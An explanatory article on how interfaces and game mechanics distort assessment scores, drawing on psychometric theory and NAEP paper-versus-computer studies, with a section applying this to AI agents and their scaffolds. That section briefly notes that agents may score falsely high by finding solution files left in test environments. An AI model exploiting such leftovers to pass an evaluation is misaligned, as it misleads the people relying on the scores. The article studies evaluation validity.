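# How interfaces and game mechanics distort scores in interactive assessments of people and AI agents

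## What construct-irrelevant variance is

In psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, construct-irrelevant variance means differences between test scores that come from something other than the skill the test is meant to measure. Suppose a test on a tablet asks for the sum of 3/4 and 1/8, and a child works out 7/8 on scrap paper. To enter it, she has to tap an icon that opens a fraction template, type 7 in the upper slot, and move the cursor to the lower slot before typing 8. She doesn't move the cursor, so the box shows 78 and the software marks the answer wrong. She scores zero, as does a boy who cannot add fractions, and nothing in the score file distinguishes her result from his.

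The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test's designers want to measure. Here it is the ability to add fractions. Testers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from answers. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support that inference, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself. It is fair to conclude from the girl's zero that she cannot yet enter a fraction on this tablet, but wrong to conclude that she cannot add fractions. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give to scores, and that testers have to check it again for new groups and new settings.

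The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the same council publishes jointly with the American Educational Research Association and the American Psychological Association, similarly defines construct-irrelevance as the degree to which scores are "affected by processes that are extraneous to the test's intended purpose". Its examples include a reading test on which some pupils already know the subject of the passage, and a mathematics test that depends on reading skills that learners of English may lack.

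An answer box is a small obstacle for a test taker, but an interactive assessment, such as a simulated chemistry bench or a game in which pupils build a bridge, may involve dozens of actions that change what happens next. All of these actions pass through the interface, which is everything the test taker uses to receive information and act, including the screen layout, controls and input formats. One slip with the controls can therefore lose a pupil far more marks than a single question is worth. For example, a pupil who drags the wrong beaker in the first minute may spend the next ten looking at a reaction that the task wasn't meant to include.

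### Too little, or something else as well

Messick named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that a test is too broad, so scores also depend on some other skill or on the method of testing. He described this excess variance as reliable, meaning that it recurs consistently. Lucky guesses tend to average out over a long test, but the girl with the tablet will fail at the fraction box on every question that uses it. A longer test of the same kind would therefore make her score more consistent without making it more accurate.

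Messick thought that every assessment had both construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, and in interactive tests, reducing one tends to increase the other. A written exam on how to run an experiment requires no controls beyond a pencil, but it leaves out most of what running an experiment involves. A simulated laboratory restores much of that, but test takers also have to handle menus, dragging and a camera angle. A designer who strips out the interface to remove this irrelevant variance can easily end up testing less of the skill itself.

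Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Irrelevant difficulty makes a task harder for some people for reasons outside the construct, so their scores are too low. Messick's example is heavy reading in a test of subject knowledge. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high. It occurs when some people notice clues to the answer in the format, or when they have seen the material before, as when a musician has already practised the piece set in a sight-reading exam. An interface can cause both kinds of easiness. A "submit" button that stays grey until the answer is correct helps anyone who notices the pattern, and a simulation whose controls copy a popular game helps people who play that game.

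Messick said realistic simulations need particular care because people use clues to find their way through a complicated scene. Suppose a simulated hospital monitor flashes red when a reading becomes dangerous. If real monitors also flash, responding to the flash is part of the nurse's job and therefore part of the construct. Otherwise, the designers have added a hint about where to look that the nurse wouldn't have on the job.

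That example also shows why people disagree about what counts as irrelevant, a question Messick called "tricky and contentious". Skill at explaining mathematics in words seems like contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a wider construct that the American mathematics teachers' council had defined to include communication. What counts as irrelevant also depends on how the score is used. If a tester wants only to predict success in a course that demands both reading and subject knowledge, reading skill improves the prediction and isn't contamination, though it becomes contamination when somebody interprets the score as a measure of subject knowledge alone.

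Michael Zieky, writing on fairness in test design, suggests listing all the knowledge, skills and abilities a person needs to take the test, then listing those the test is meant to measure. Anything that appears only on the first list is a possible source of irrelevant variance. For the tablet question, that would include reading the instructions, recognising the template icon and moving a cursor between slots. Such a skill distorts scores only if some test takers don't have enough of it.

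To find out whether an unwanted skill is affecting scores, a tester needs evidence from outside the scores. Messick treats the skill as a rival explanation and tries to rule it out. The tester can ask children to think aloud as they work, which would quickly expose the cursor problem, or change the answer box and see whether scores change. A correlation between test scores and skill with tablets is weaker evidence, because children who are good at mathematics may also be good with tablets for reasons unrelated to the answer box.

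### Equal and unequal penalties

It matters whether an awkward interface lowers everyone's score by the same amount. Psychometricians have formal models of how an interface skill and a construct combine in one score, but an example with four invented pupils is enough to show the main point. The first column of scores in the table shows what each pupil would get, out of 100, if the interface caused no trouble. The pass mark is 60.

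| Pupil | No interface trouble | Everyone loses 10 | Losses differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 80 | 70 | 58 (loses 22) |
| Ben | 72 | 62 | 72 (loses 0) |
| Carla | 64 | 54 | 62 (loses 2) |
| Dev | 56 | 46 | 40 (loses 16) |
| Average | 68 | 58 | 58 |

When everyone loses 10 points, the ranking and the gaps between scores stay the same, so Ana still beats Ben by 8. A teacher who only wants to pick the strongest pupil can safely use these scores. But the scores understate how much each pupil knows. Carla now fails even though she knows enough to pass, and the claim that the class has mastered 58 percent of the material is 10 points too low.

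When pupils lose different numbers of points, their ranking changes too. Ana falls from first to third and fails, while Carla finishes above her and passes. The average is still 58 in both penalty columns, and two of the four pupils pass in each, so a school that looked only at averages and pass rates could not tell which kind of penalty had affected its scores.

Strictly speaking, only the unequal penalty adds variance, because subtracting the same amount from every score lowers them all without changing their spread. Messick's definition of irrelevant difficulty also fits the unequal case, since he wrote of tasks that are harder "for some individuals or groups". The equal penalty still makes the scores misleading as a measure of how much people know.

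Zieky also distinguishes irrelevant variance that follows group membership from irrelevant variance that is random. Both damage validity, but he considers only the first unfair. If Ana and Dev lost points because they have no computer at home, the test is unfair to pupils without computers. If they lost points because they happened to sit at the two desks with faulty mice, the test is inaccurate but not unfair, because over many pupils bad luck spreads evenly across groups. In a class of four, however, both faulty mice could easily go to pupils from the same group. Ana also fails whether she lost points because of a faulty mouse or because she has no computer at home.

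### Effect sizes

Ten points may be a lot on one test and very little on another, so researchers usually express differences in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how spread out scores are. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each score and the average score. In the first column of the table, the distances are 12, 4, 4 and 12, the average of their squares is 80, and the SD is about 8.9. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the SD. The loss of 10 points is about 1.1 SD, which is very large only because the invented pupils' scores are so close together.

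A more ordinary case would be a test with an SD of 20 points on which pupils average 4 points, or 0.2 SD, less on a computer than on paper. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.2 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the paper group to about the 42nd percentile, and a drop of 0.5 SD would move the same pupil to about the 31st. If the pass mark were the paper average, a general drop of 0.2 SD would cause about eight more pupils in every hundred to fail. So a small effect can change the result for a fair number of pupils, most of them close to the pass mark.

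These numbers can mislead in two ways. First, the SD depends on who took the test. The same 4 points would be 0.4 SD in a selective school where scores spread half as widely. Second, an effect size that compares averages, as in Math Online, a US trial of paper and computer tests, describes only the average loss. Both penalty columns in the table have an effect size of 1.1 SD, although one keeps the ranking and the other changes it substantially. To see an unequal penalty, a researcher has to look at how much each person lost.

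### Why the question arises for AI agents

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or press a button. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that supplies instructions, tools and memory and runs the model in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and the current state of the environment. The model returns text that names an action, the scaffold carries out the action and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

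The scaffold's observation format and action format serve the same purposes as the child's screen and answer box. The observation format is how the model receives the state of its surroundings. A web page can arrive as a screenshot or as the structured text underneath it, and Anthropic's engineers found that text worked better for summarising an encyclopedia article and screenshots worked better for shopping. The action format is the syntax the model must use to act, such as a pair of screen coordinates for a mouse click, a named tool with its settings, or an edit to a file. Suppose a model finds the faulty line in a program and works out the right correction, but the scaffold rejects its edit because the command misquotes the old line by one space. If the evaluator wanted to measure skill at finding and fixing faults, any marks lost to that rejection are construct-irrelevant, as with the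 fraction box.

Messick's two directions, irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness, also apply to AI agents. Anthropic describes an example of irrelevant difficulty from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A task could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the checking code looked in one particular place, so an agent could fail with a script that worked. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of two sources of irrelevant easiness. Models may find solution files left in the test environment, and a system trained on a benchmark's format may score higher than it would on unfamiliar material.

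Giving every model the same scaffold does not necessarily make the penalty equal, because one developer may have trained its model on exactly the edit format that the scaffold uses, while a rival's model has had little exposure to it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) warns that a public leaderboard with one fixed scaffold can favour one model over another. The models are then in the same position as Ana and Ben in the last column of the table.

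The other approach is to adapt the set-up to each model. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance by changing its prompts, tools or amount of reasoning. The International Network uses the term slightly more broadly, for bringing out whatever level of ability the evaluation is about. Poor elicitation underestimates a model's ability, but too much of it on the same questions can overestimate that ability, because the evaluator ends up fitting the set-up to those questions. The Network therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results on another. Identical conditions make models easier to compare, but testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

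A tester can put the tablet away and ask the child aloud what three quarters plus one eighth is. Evaluators can't remove the interface when they test an agent, because a model cannot act without a scaffold, so every score for acting reflects both a model and an interface. But evaluators can run the same model through many scaffolds, starting fresh each time, whereas a child would remember the questions.

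Whether to count the scaffold's influence as error depends on the claim, as with reading skill. A company choosing a coding agent to buy wants to know how the model and scaffold perform together, so the scaffold's influence belongs in the score. A government institute assessing whether a model could help someone break into a network has to consider whatever software a future user might put around the model. For claims about the model itself, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.

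## How an interface can change a score, in theory

An interface can lower or raise a test taker's score at any point between reading a question and handing in the answer. Most research on where this happens compares paper and computer versions of school tests to find mode effects, which are changes in performance when the same question moves from one medium to another. *Making sense of mode effects* (Sweiry, 2025), a report for the English exam regulator Ofqual, reviews studies published since 2000 and traces these effects to four stages of answering a question.

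### Four stages of answering

Information presentation covers everything a test taker has to take in before working on an answer. In the digital version of PIRLS, an international reading test for primary schools, a child clicks a tab to open a question, which then covers part of the passage. To see the whole passage again, she has to hide the question and remember it. Buerger and colleagues, whose work Sweiry cites, gave 12- and 13-year-olds a reading test on paper and on computer. The first two questions on each text were on the same double page as the text in the paper version, but not in the computer version. Those questions were slightly easier on paper.

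At the next stage, an interface can change the thinking a question requires. Hughes and colleagues gave about 1,500 pupils questions from GCSE mathematics, which pupils in England usually take at 16. Each pupil did half the questions on paper and half on screen. One question showed a diagram with two unknown angles. The average score for the first angle was 0.44 on paper and 0.38 on screen, and for the second it was 0.25 on paper and 0.18 on screen. Pupils working on screen had scratch paper, but only 40 percent of them wrote anything on it, while 76 percent of those working on paper wrote out calculations or marked up the diagram. Writing an angle into a diagram is easier than remembering it while working out the next one.

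The response mechanism is the means of giving an answer, such as a fraction box. In Buerger and colleagues' reading test, questions that used drop-down menus were harder on the computer than on paper, whether or not pupils had to scroll through the menu. The difference was small, and there was none for ordinary multiple-choice questions.

Appraisal strategy, the last stage, is how people check and change their answers. Threlfall and colleagues asked pupils to add two circles to a grid to make a symmetrical pattern. The success rate was 64.5 percent on paper and 88.1 percent on screen. A pupil with a pencil has to picture the finished pattern before drawing, whereas a pupil at a screen can place the circles, see whether the pattern looks right, and move them if it doesn't. This effect is much bigger than the others, but most of the evidence that screens allow such shortcuts comes from this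 one study.

Paper is also an interface, and sometimes it is the one that distorts scores. Clesham compared paper and on-screen versions of a task in which pupils had to connect a bulb, a switch and a battery in a circuit. On paper, pupils lost credit if they left a gap of more than a millimetre between a wire and a symbol. On screen, they dragged the ends of the parts together and the software left no gaps, so they did better. If the task is meant to test how well pupils understand circuits, the paper version added an irrelevant difficulty.

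### What games add

Sweiry's stages describe one question at a time. In a game, the rules, opponents and rewards can also affect the score. *Validity Threats in Quantitative Data Collection With Games* (Gundry and Deterding, 2019) identifies three features of games that threaten the validity of research data: complexity, unwanted variance and social framing.

The parts of a game depend on one another, so changing one usually changes others. A time limit turns chess into speed chess, which people recognise as a different game, but a limit on the length of a match makes little difference to the shooting game *Quake*. Carnagey and Anderson wanted to vary only whether a racing game rewarded violence, but players in the version that did competed to survive as well as to win the race, while players in the comparison version could only race. Any difference between the groups might therefore have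 come from the extra competition. A tester who adds a timer to a puzzle runs a similar risk, because the timer may change which strategies work as well as how much pressure players feel.

People who play the same game don't necessarily face the same tasks, which adds unwanted variance to their scores. They choose different routes, run into random events and meet opponents of different strengths. The makers of an online game may change it halfway through a study, or give different players different versions. A larger sample averages out random differences, but not differences that correlate with players' characteristics. Some games automatically become easier for players who struggle. That keeps the game enjoyable, but it could give weak and strong players similar scores.

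Social framing matters because people behave differently when they think of something as a game. Gundry and Deterding imagine a game meant to find out which ice cream people like. If answering "chocolate" helps a player win, someone who prefers strawberry may well give that answer. They would do so because they want to win, not because they have trouble with the controls.

Gundry and Deterding also discuss threats that come from the players, such as already knowing the controls from other games. Their database search found only ten relevant papers, and they call their scheme a first draft. It is a useful checklist for designers, but it doesn't show how large any of these effects are.

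### Two models of a score

Estimating the size of an effect requires a formula for how interface skill and the construct combine. The compensatory model adds them:

score = skill + weight × interface skill + error

In a compensatory model, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The score is the sum of the skill being tested, interface skill multiplied by a weight, and an error term for luck. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and interface skill is measured in points above or below the average. A pupil with a tested skill of 70 who is 10 points below average with the controls can expect a score of 65. A pupil with a tested skill of 62 who is 10 points above average can expect 67.

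Horkay and colleagues reasoned similarly in a study of essay writing among 13- and 14-year-olds, which Sweiry also reviews. Skill at writing on paper accounted for 36 percent of the variance in scores for typed essays, and keyboard skill for another 11 percent. Yet average scores on paper and computer did not differ significantly.

The conjunctive model multiplies instead, because success requires both the skill and every interface action:

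chance of success = skill × (reliability of each action)^(number of actions)

Skill here means the chance that a person would solve the task if the controls never failed. Someone with a skill of 0.8 who gets each action right 95 percent of the time has a 0.48 chance of finishing a task with ten actions. If they get each action right 99 percent of the time, the chance is 0.72. The table also covers tasks with fifty actions and a less skilled person.

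| Reliability of each action | Skill 0.8, 10 actions | Skill 0.8, 50 actions | Skill 0.4, 10 actions | Skill 0.4, 50 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 99% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 99.9% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

In this model, good control skills can never raise a person's score above their true skill, so the model allows for irrelevant difficulty but not irrelevant easiness. It can't describe the symmetry question, where the screen gave pupils an easier way to the answer. Irrelevant difficulty alone can still change a ranking, though. Over ten actions, a person with a skill of 0.6 and 99 percent reliability succeeds 54 percent of the time, more often than the person with a skill of 0.8 and 95 percent reliability.

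The models' predictions differ most for long tasks. In the compensatory model, poor control skills lower the score by the same number of points on a long task as on a short one, unless the tester gives the interface a larger weight on long tasks. In the conjunctive model, the losses compound with each action. Two people with a skill of 0.8, one with 95 percent reliability and the other with 99 percent, are 24 percentage points apart on a task with ten actions and 42 points apart on one with fifty. The gap is widest at around forty actions and then narrows, because eventually both people fail almost every time.

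In the compensatory model, practice with the controls adds the same number of points for everyone. In the conjunctive model, it adds more for skilled people. Going from 95 to 99 percent reliability on a ten-action task adds 24 points for someone with a skill of 0.8 and 12 points for someone with a skill of 0.4, although the chance of success rises by about half in both cases. Once slips are rare, further practice adds little. Gong and colleagues reported a similar levelling-off among 1,300 middle-school pupils who typed essays. Keyboard skill was closely related to writing quality up to a certain threshold, and less closely above it. A compensatory model with one fixed weight cannot represent such a threshold.

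The spread of scores is the other place where the models differ. In the compensatory model,

variance of scores = variance of skill + weight² × variance of interface skill + 2 × weight × covariance + variance of error

where the covariance measures how far the two skills rise and fall together. If both skills have an SD of 10, the weight is 0.5 and the skills are unrelated, the interface raises the SD of scores from 10 to about 11.2, leaving error aside. If the skills correlate at 0.4, the SD becomes about 12.8. So the interface usually spreads scores out, unless everyone handles it equally well.

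In the conjunctive model, an interface can narrow the gap between people's scores even if everyone handles it equally well. With perfect controls, people with skills of 0.8 and 0.4 score 40 points apart. At 95 percent reliability per action, the gap is 24 points on a ten-action task and 3 points on a fifty-action task. A long, fiddly task can therefore make a strong group and a weak group look almost the same.

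These figures assume that one slip ruins the task and that slips are independent of one another. An undo button can keep a slip from ruining the task. If someone notices and repairs four out of five slips, reliability per action rises from 95 to 99 percent, and success on the ten-action task rises from 0.48 to 0.72. An AI agent can recover in the same way by reading an error message and sending a corrected command.

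Errors are not independent when the same people make them every time. Imagine a class in which 95 percent of pupils can always drag an object correctly and 5 percent never can. Across the class, each drag still works 95 percent of the time. But if all the pupils have a skill of 0.8, their average success is 0.76, whether the task needs ten drags or fifty. To distinguish this case from the one in the table, a tester has to know who made the errors as well as how many there were.

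Both models also assume that the interface doesn't affect the skill itself, which is doubtful. Sweiry argues that many mode effects arise because handling the screen uses up working memory that the problem needs. Pengelley and colleagues gave 263 pupils aged 13 and 14 calculations about electric circuits, on paper and on computer. On hard questions, pupils averaged 1.5 marks out of 4 on paper and 1.03 on computer. On easy questions, they averaged 2.65 on paper and 2.92 on computer. A fixed penalty or a string of unreliable actions would have lowered both scores. Limited working memory explains why pupils lost marks only on hard questions, since easy ones leave some to spare. It doesn't explain the gain on easy questions, though Pengelley and colleagues suggest that the computer version may have been more engaging.

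### When control skill belongs in the score

Whether interface skill is contamination depends on the claim the score is meant to support, as it did with reading skill, so neither formula can settle it. Suppose players in a game steer a drone with a joystick to photograph places marked on a map. A company hiring drone pilots wants steady steering to count, but a geography teacher testing map reading doesn't. If a player has a map-reading skill of 0.8 and makes ten manoeuvres, each with 95 percent reliability, the resulting score of 0.48 is right for the company but 0.32 too low for the teacher.

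The symmetry question raises the same issue. Threlfall and colleagues say the paper version is more valid if understanding symmetry includes being able to picture a pattern in advance. If recognising symmetry is enough, the paper version requires an irrelevant skill. What reading tests measure has changed. Scrolling and moving between several texts look like obstacles if the test is meant to measure understanding of a single passage. But they are a normal part of reading online, and the 2018 framework for PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, counts searching for and selecting texts as part of reading. For AI agents, working out unfamiliar controls can also be part of what a test is meant to measure, as in the games of ARC-AGI-3.

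In evidence-centered design, a method that Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed, designers separate focal skills, which the claim is about, from additional skills, which a task also requires. This resembles Zieky's pair of lists, but designers make the distinction before they write any tasks. For each additional skill, they can reduce the demand, make sure that everyone can meet it, or measure the skill separately. In the drone game, steering is focal for the company and additional for the teacher, who might let pupils practise first or replace the joystick with a click on the map.

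### A study that scored computer skills

In spring 2003 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the United States, tried measuring the additional skill separately. NAEP's *Problem Solving in Technology-Rich Environments* (Bennett, Persky and colleagues, 2007) describes the study, which used a nationally representative sample of 2,110 eighth-graders, mostly aged 13 or 14, from 222 schools. The researchers randomly assigned pupils within each school to one of two tasks. In Search, 1,077 pupils had about 40 minutes to search a simulated web of some 5,000 pages and explain why scientists use helium balloons to explore space and the atmosphere. In Simulation, 1,033 pupils varied a balloon's load and amount of helium, then explained how these affected its altitude.

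The construct, problem solving in technology-rich environments, had two parts. Scientific inquiry included finding relevant information, running experiments and interpreting the results. Computer skills were the "largely mechanical operations" of using a computer, such as pointing, clicking and typing. Computer skills were therefore focal for the total score but additional for the inquiry scores.

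The software recorded every action, and the designers decided which ones counted as evidence of which skill. A pupil who tested loads of 10, 50 and 90 pounds got full credit for choosing experiments, which counted towards inquiry. Errors with the experiment tools counted against computer skills. A statistical model called a Bayesian network then used each piece of evidence to update the estimated probability that the pupil had the skill. For Simulation, the model also allowed for irrelevant influences on a single problem, such as misreading the directions or already knowing something about balloons.

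The table shows the scores NAEP reported, with inquiry in Simulation split into exploration and synthesis (drawing conclusions). Reliability here means internal consistency, which is how well the pieces of evidence behind a score agree, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score | Pieces of evidence | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search: total | 11 | .74 |
| Search: scientific inquiry | 5 | .65 |
| Search: computer skills | 6 | .73 |
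| Simulation: total | 28 | .89 |
| Simulation: exploration | 11 | .78 |
| Simulation: synthesis | 8 | .73 |
| Simulation: computer skills | 9 | .74 |

All of these are above the average of .62 for the hands-on tasks in NAEP's ordinary science test. But recurring trouble with an interface also makes scores consistent, so reliability can't show whether the study separated the two skills.

After adjusting for measurement error, NAEP found a correlation of .57 between the scores for inquiry and computer skills in Search. In Simulation, the three part-scores correlated at .73 to .74. These correlations are lower than those between the parts of NAEP's ordinary science test, which are .90 to .93, so the new scores seem to have measured partly different things.

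However, the separation was poor. Pupils had also answered ten questions about computers and ten about science. In Search, the inquiry score correlated .55 with knowledge of computers and .39 with knowledge of science. One explanation is that computer skills affected the inquiry score, since a pupil who struggles to move between pages will find fewer relevant ones. Another is that the science questions were about balloons, whereas the inquiry score depended heavily on finding relevant pages. In Simulation, where the science questions also covered how to design experiments, both inquiry scores correlated more strongly with knowledge of science than with knowledge of computers. NAEP calls all these correlations only suggestive, because the knowledge tests were so short.

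The computer skills score in Simulation had the opposite problem. It mainly reflected how many characters pupils typed in their conclusions, with correlations of .72 to .78, and pupils may write little because they type slowly or because they have nothing to say about the topic. The researchers had planned to use other signs of trouble with the interface, such as how often pupils pressed Cancel, but dropped several because they added little to the measurement.

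An action labelled a computer skill can still affect the science score. If a pupil can't work the control for setting the load, she can't run the right experiments, and she may lose credit for both skills. Removing this overlap takes further statistical correction or a different task. Bennett and colleagues also warn that two tasks are too few to support conclusions about how well American pupils solve problems with technology in general.

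### Skills and their contexts

Some language testers think it is a mistake to separate a skill from the task used to measure it. Lay and colleagues (2017), in *A case for the use of the ability-in language user-in context orientation*, argue that a person and a task continually change each other during a game-based test, so a score can't describe the person's ability alone. They say conventional testers treat tasks as a "necessary evil" for measuring something inside the person. One of their examples is DiCerbo's study of persistence in the children's game *Poptropica*. Whether a child sticks with a difficult quest depends partly on whether the quest interests her, so it is hard to say how persistent she is apart from any particular task.

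This is a serious objection to the conjunctive model, in which a skill of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success with controls that never fail. Nobody can observe that chance directly, because every task has some interface, even if it is only a spoken question.

But the objection doesn't make every influence on a score relevant. Lay and colleagues say that familiarity with computers, or access to them, is a confounding variable, and they acknowledge that such influences are hard to separate from the relevant ones. They also cite advice that testers should limit their conclusions when scores on performance tests aren't fully comparable. In practice, the claim has to name the context. For example, a tester might say that a pupil can design experiments in a balloon simulation with these tools, after a short tutorial, instead of saying only that she can design experiments.

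The narrower claim is safer but less useful, since few people care about balloon simulations for their own sake. A broader claim needs evidence that scores and rankings stay much the same when pupils work on the same problems with different controls.

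## Paper and computer versions of the same school test

Researchers can test whether a computer's controls change scores by giving the same questions to two similar groups of pupils, one on paper and one on computer. NAEP ran such a trial, Math Online, with a nationally representative sample of eighth-graders in spring 2001. Bennett, Braswell and colleagues (2008) report in *Does it Matter if I Take My Mathematics Test on Computer?* that pupils did slightly worse on computer, and that those who were slow or inaccurate with the controls did worse than their mathematical skill would predict. Random assignment makes the first result fairly secure, but the second is harder to interpret.

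### A randomised trial in mathematics

In nearly every school, pupils were randomly assigned to take the test on computer (1,016 in all) or on paper (954). Everyone began with the same 20 multiple-choice questions on paper. The computer group averaged 12.4 correct answers and the paper group 12.3, so the groups started at about the same level. Both then had 45 minutes for 26 more questions, ten of which required pupils to produce an answer, for example by entering a number or explaining their reasoning. The computer group had a tutorial on the controls before this second part.

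The computer group averaged 198 and the paper group 202, on a scale with an average of about 200 and an SD of 30. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 SD, which would move a pupil from the middle of the paper group to about the 44th percentile. The comparison leaves out 56 pupils in the computer group who had no usable results because of technical problems.

Scores varied more on computer (SD 32) than on paper (SD 27), as the compensatory model predicts if some pupils handle the interface better than others. To produce all the extra spread, the interface's effect on scores would need an SD of about 17 points if interface skill were unrelated to mathematics skill, or about 9 if the two correlated at 0.4. These are upper estimates, because luck may also have affected scores more on computer. Even so, an average loss of 4 points could easily hide much larger losses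 for some pupils and gains for others.

The loss was spread across most of the test. Bennett and colleagues estimated the difficulty of 25 of the questions in each version and found them harder on computer by an average of 0.22 logits. A logit is a unit based on the natural logarithm of the odds of success. If half of all pupils get a question right, making it 0.22 logits harder lowers that share to about 44 or 45 percent. The average loss across the test was also about 5 percentage points. Questions that were hard on paper were also hard on computer, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at .96.

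Three of the questions asked for the value of a point on a number line. On paper, pupils wrote the value in a space. On computer, they first had to choose a template for a whole number, decimal, fraction or mixed number, and then type the value. These questions were 0.30 to 0.41 logits harder on computer, which is consistent with the template hindering pupils, as the fraction box did the girl with the tablet.

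But the templates can't account for the overall result, because the question with the biggest shift, 0.81 logits, had hardly changed in the move to computer, while another that the designers had to change a lot became 0.42 logits easier. The kind of answer required seems to matter more than the amount of redesign. Questions that required pupils to produce an answer became 0.31 logits harder on average, and multiple-choice questions 0.16. Some multiple-choice questions also shifted substantially, perhaps because pupils made less use of scratch paper or the on-screen calculator.

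The equipment may have contributed too. About 62 percent of the computer group used laptops that NAEP staff brought to the school, at a time when few schools had laptops. Bennett and colleagues estimated that the average would have risen from 198 to 200 if everyone had used a school computer, and to 199 if no sessions had been interrupted. The two estimates overlap because many of the interruptions happened on laptops. The first estimate is rather uncertain because schools weren't assigned to laptops at random.

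The trial was too small to show much about whether the computer affected some groups more than others. Black pupils scored an average of 9 points lower on computer and white pupils 3 points lower, but only about 130 Black pupils took each version, and neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant difference was for pupils with a parent who had graduated from college, who scored 6 points lower on computer. They were the largest of the groups by parents' education, which made a difference of that size easier to detect, so the result doesn't show that children of graduates are worse with computers.

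### Separating input skill from mathematics

During the tutorial, the software timed and checked pupils as they typed a short passage, changed a word, scrolled, clicked, entered a mixed number and used the calculator. Each pupil in the computer group received separate scores for input accuracy and input speed. A questionnaire about their computer use gave a third score, for experience.

Bennett and colleagues then used regression to find the weighted sum of measures that best predicted scores on the computer test. The 20 paper questions alone accounted for 49 percent of the variance in those scores, and adding the three computer measures raised this to 57 percent. For comparison, adding American college admissions test scores to school grades raises the explained variance in first-year college grades by only 5 or 6 percentage points.

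Accuracy and speed both helped to predict scores, but self-reported experience did not significantly improve the prediction. By 2001, 83 percent of the pupils had a computer at home, but pupils who used one often were evidently not always quick with it. A tester who relies on a questionnaire to detect interface trouble could easily miss it.

The extra 8 points may not all be due to the interface. Input speed also correlated .44 with the paper questions, which required no computer, so pupils who were good at mathematics tended to be quick with the controls. The regression adjusts for the paper questions, but 20 multiple-choice questions measure mathematical ability imperfectly, so some differences in ability remain. Speed may predict the computer score partly because it reflects those remaining differences.

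The published correlations make it possible to estimate how serious this problem is. Suppose speed and the computer score are related only because both reflect mathematical ability. The correlation between them should then be

expected correlation = (.44 × .72) / reliability of the paper questions

where .44 is the correlation of the paper questions with speed and .72 is their correlation with the computer score. Measurement error in the paper questions weakens both of these correlations, and dividing by the reliability corrects for that. The table compares the expected correlation with the one that Bennett and colleagues observed. The last column gives the percentage points of variance that speed would appear to add to the prediction, even though the interface had no effect.

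| Reliability of the paper questions | Expected correlation of speed with computer score | Variance speed appears to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | .32 | 0 |
| 0.8 | .40 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | .45 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | .53 | 5.5 |
| Observed in the trial | .54 | 6.2 |

If the paper questions had a reliability of 0.7 to 0.8, which would be ordinary for a test of that length, leftover differences in ability would explain between about an eighth and three-eighths of what speed adds. To explain all of it, the reliability would have to be as low as 0.59. The correlation of 0.72 would then require the computer test to have a reliability of 0.88. That would normally take a test about five times as long as the paper one, but the computer test had only six more questions. Imperfect measurement therefore probably accounts for some of the 8 points, but not most of them.

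However, the accuracy measure had a reliability of only .48, so the regression probably understates how much accuracy matters.

That still doesn't show that the interface caused the rest. The first 20 questions were all multiple choice, whereas the computer test also asked for explanations. Pupils who type quickly may be better at writing explanations, which would also help them on paper. Bennett and colleagues point out that they could have checked this by measuring computer skills in the paper group too. If typing speed had predicted paper scores equally well, the interface would have been an unlikely cause.

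An earlier, smaller experiment did include that comparison. Michael Russell randomly assigned pupils in Massachusetts to answer six open-ended mathematics questions on paper or on computer, and gave everyone a keyboard test. As Bennett and colleagues describe it, working on computer lowered scores, but less so for pupils with better keyboard skills. This is better evidence of an interface effect than the regression in Math Online, although it comes from only two schools and questions that all required typing.

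### Typed and handwritten essays

An essay requires much more typing than a mathematics test, yet pupils in NAEP's essay study, Writing Online (2002), did not score significantly lower on computer. The study, reported in *Does it Matter if I Take My Writing Test on Computer?* (Horkay, Bennett and colleagues, 2006), compared 1,255 eighth-graders who typed two essays with 2,878 others who had handwritten essays on the same topics a little earlier that year. To check whether markers preferred one format, the researchers had typists copy a sample of the handwritten essays, mistakes included, and markers scored the copies alongside the essays that pupils had typed. The typed copies scored lower than the handwritten originals on one topic and higher on the other, by less than 0.1 SD both times.

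The two groups were not randomly assigned, so the comparison of averages is weaker than the one in Math Online. But the evidence about individual pupils is stronger. Some of those who typed their essays had already written different essays on paper for NAEP's ordinary test, so Horkay and colleagues could predict scores in both directions. Computer skills added 11 percentage points to the prediction of typed scores from paper scores, but less than 2 points in the reverse direction.

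Typing skill improved the two predictions by very different amounts. If it were merely a proxy for writing ability that the essays had measured badly, the amounts should have been similar, because the typed and handwritten tests had similar reliability (.77 and .73). Some of the gap may be due to Horkay and colleagues choosing the weights in their measure of computer skills to predict typed essays. But they chose the weights using a separate sample of pupils, and the weights seem unlikely to account for such a large gap.

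Essays were scored from 1 to 6. If two pupils wrote equally well on paper, but one had computer skills 1 SD above average and the other 1 SD below, the model predicted that their scores on computer would differ by 0.9 points. Average scores on paper and computer were nevertheless much the same, which suggests that some pupils did better on computer than they would have on paper while others did worse.

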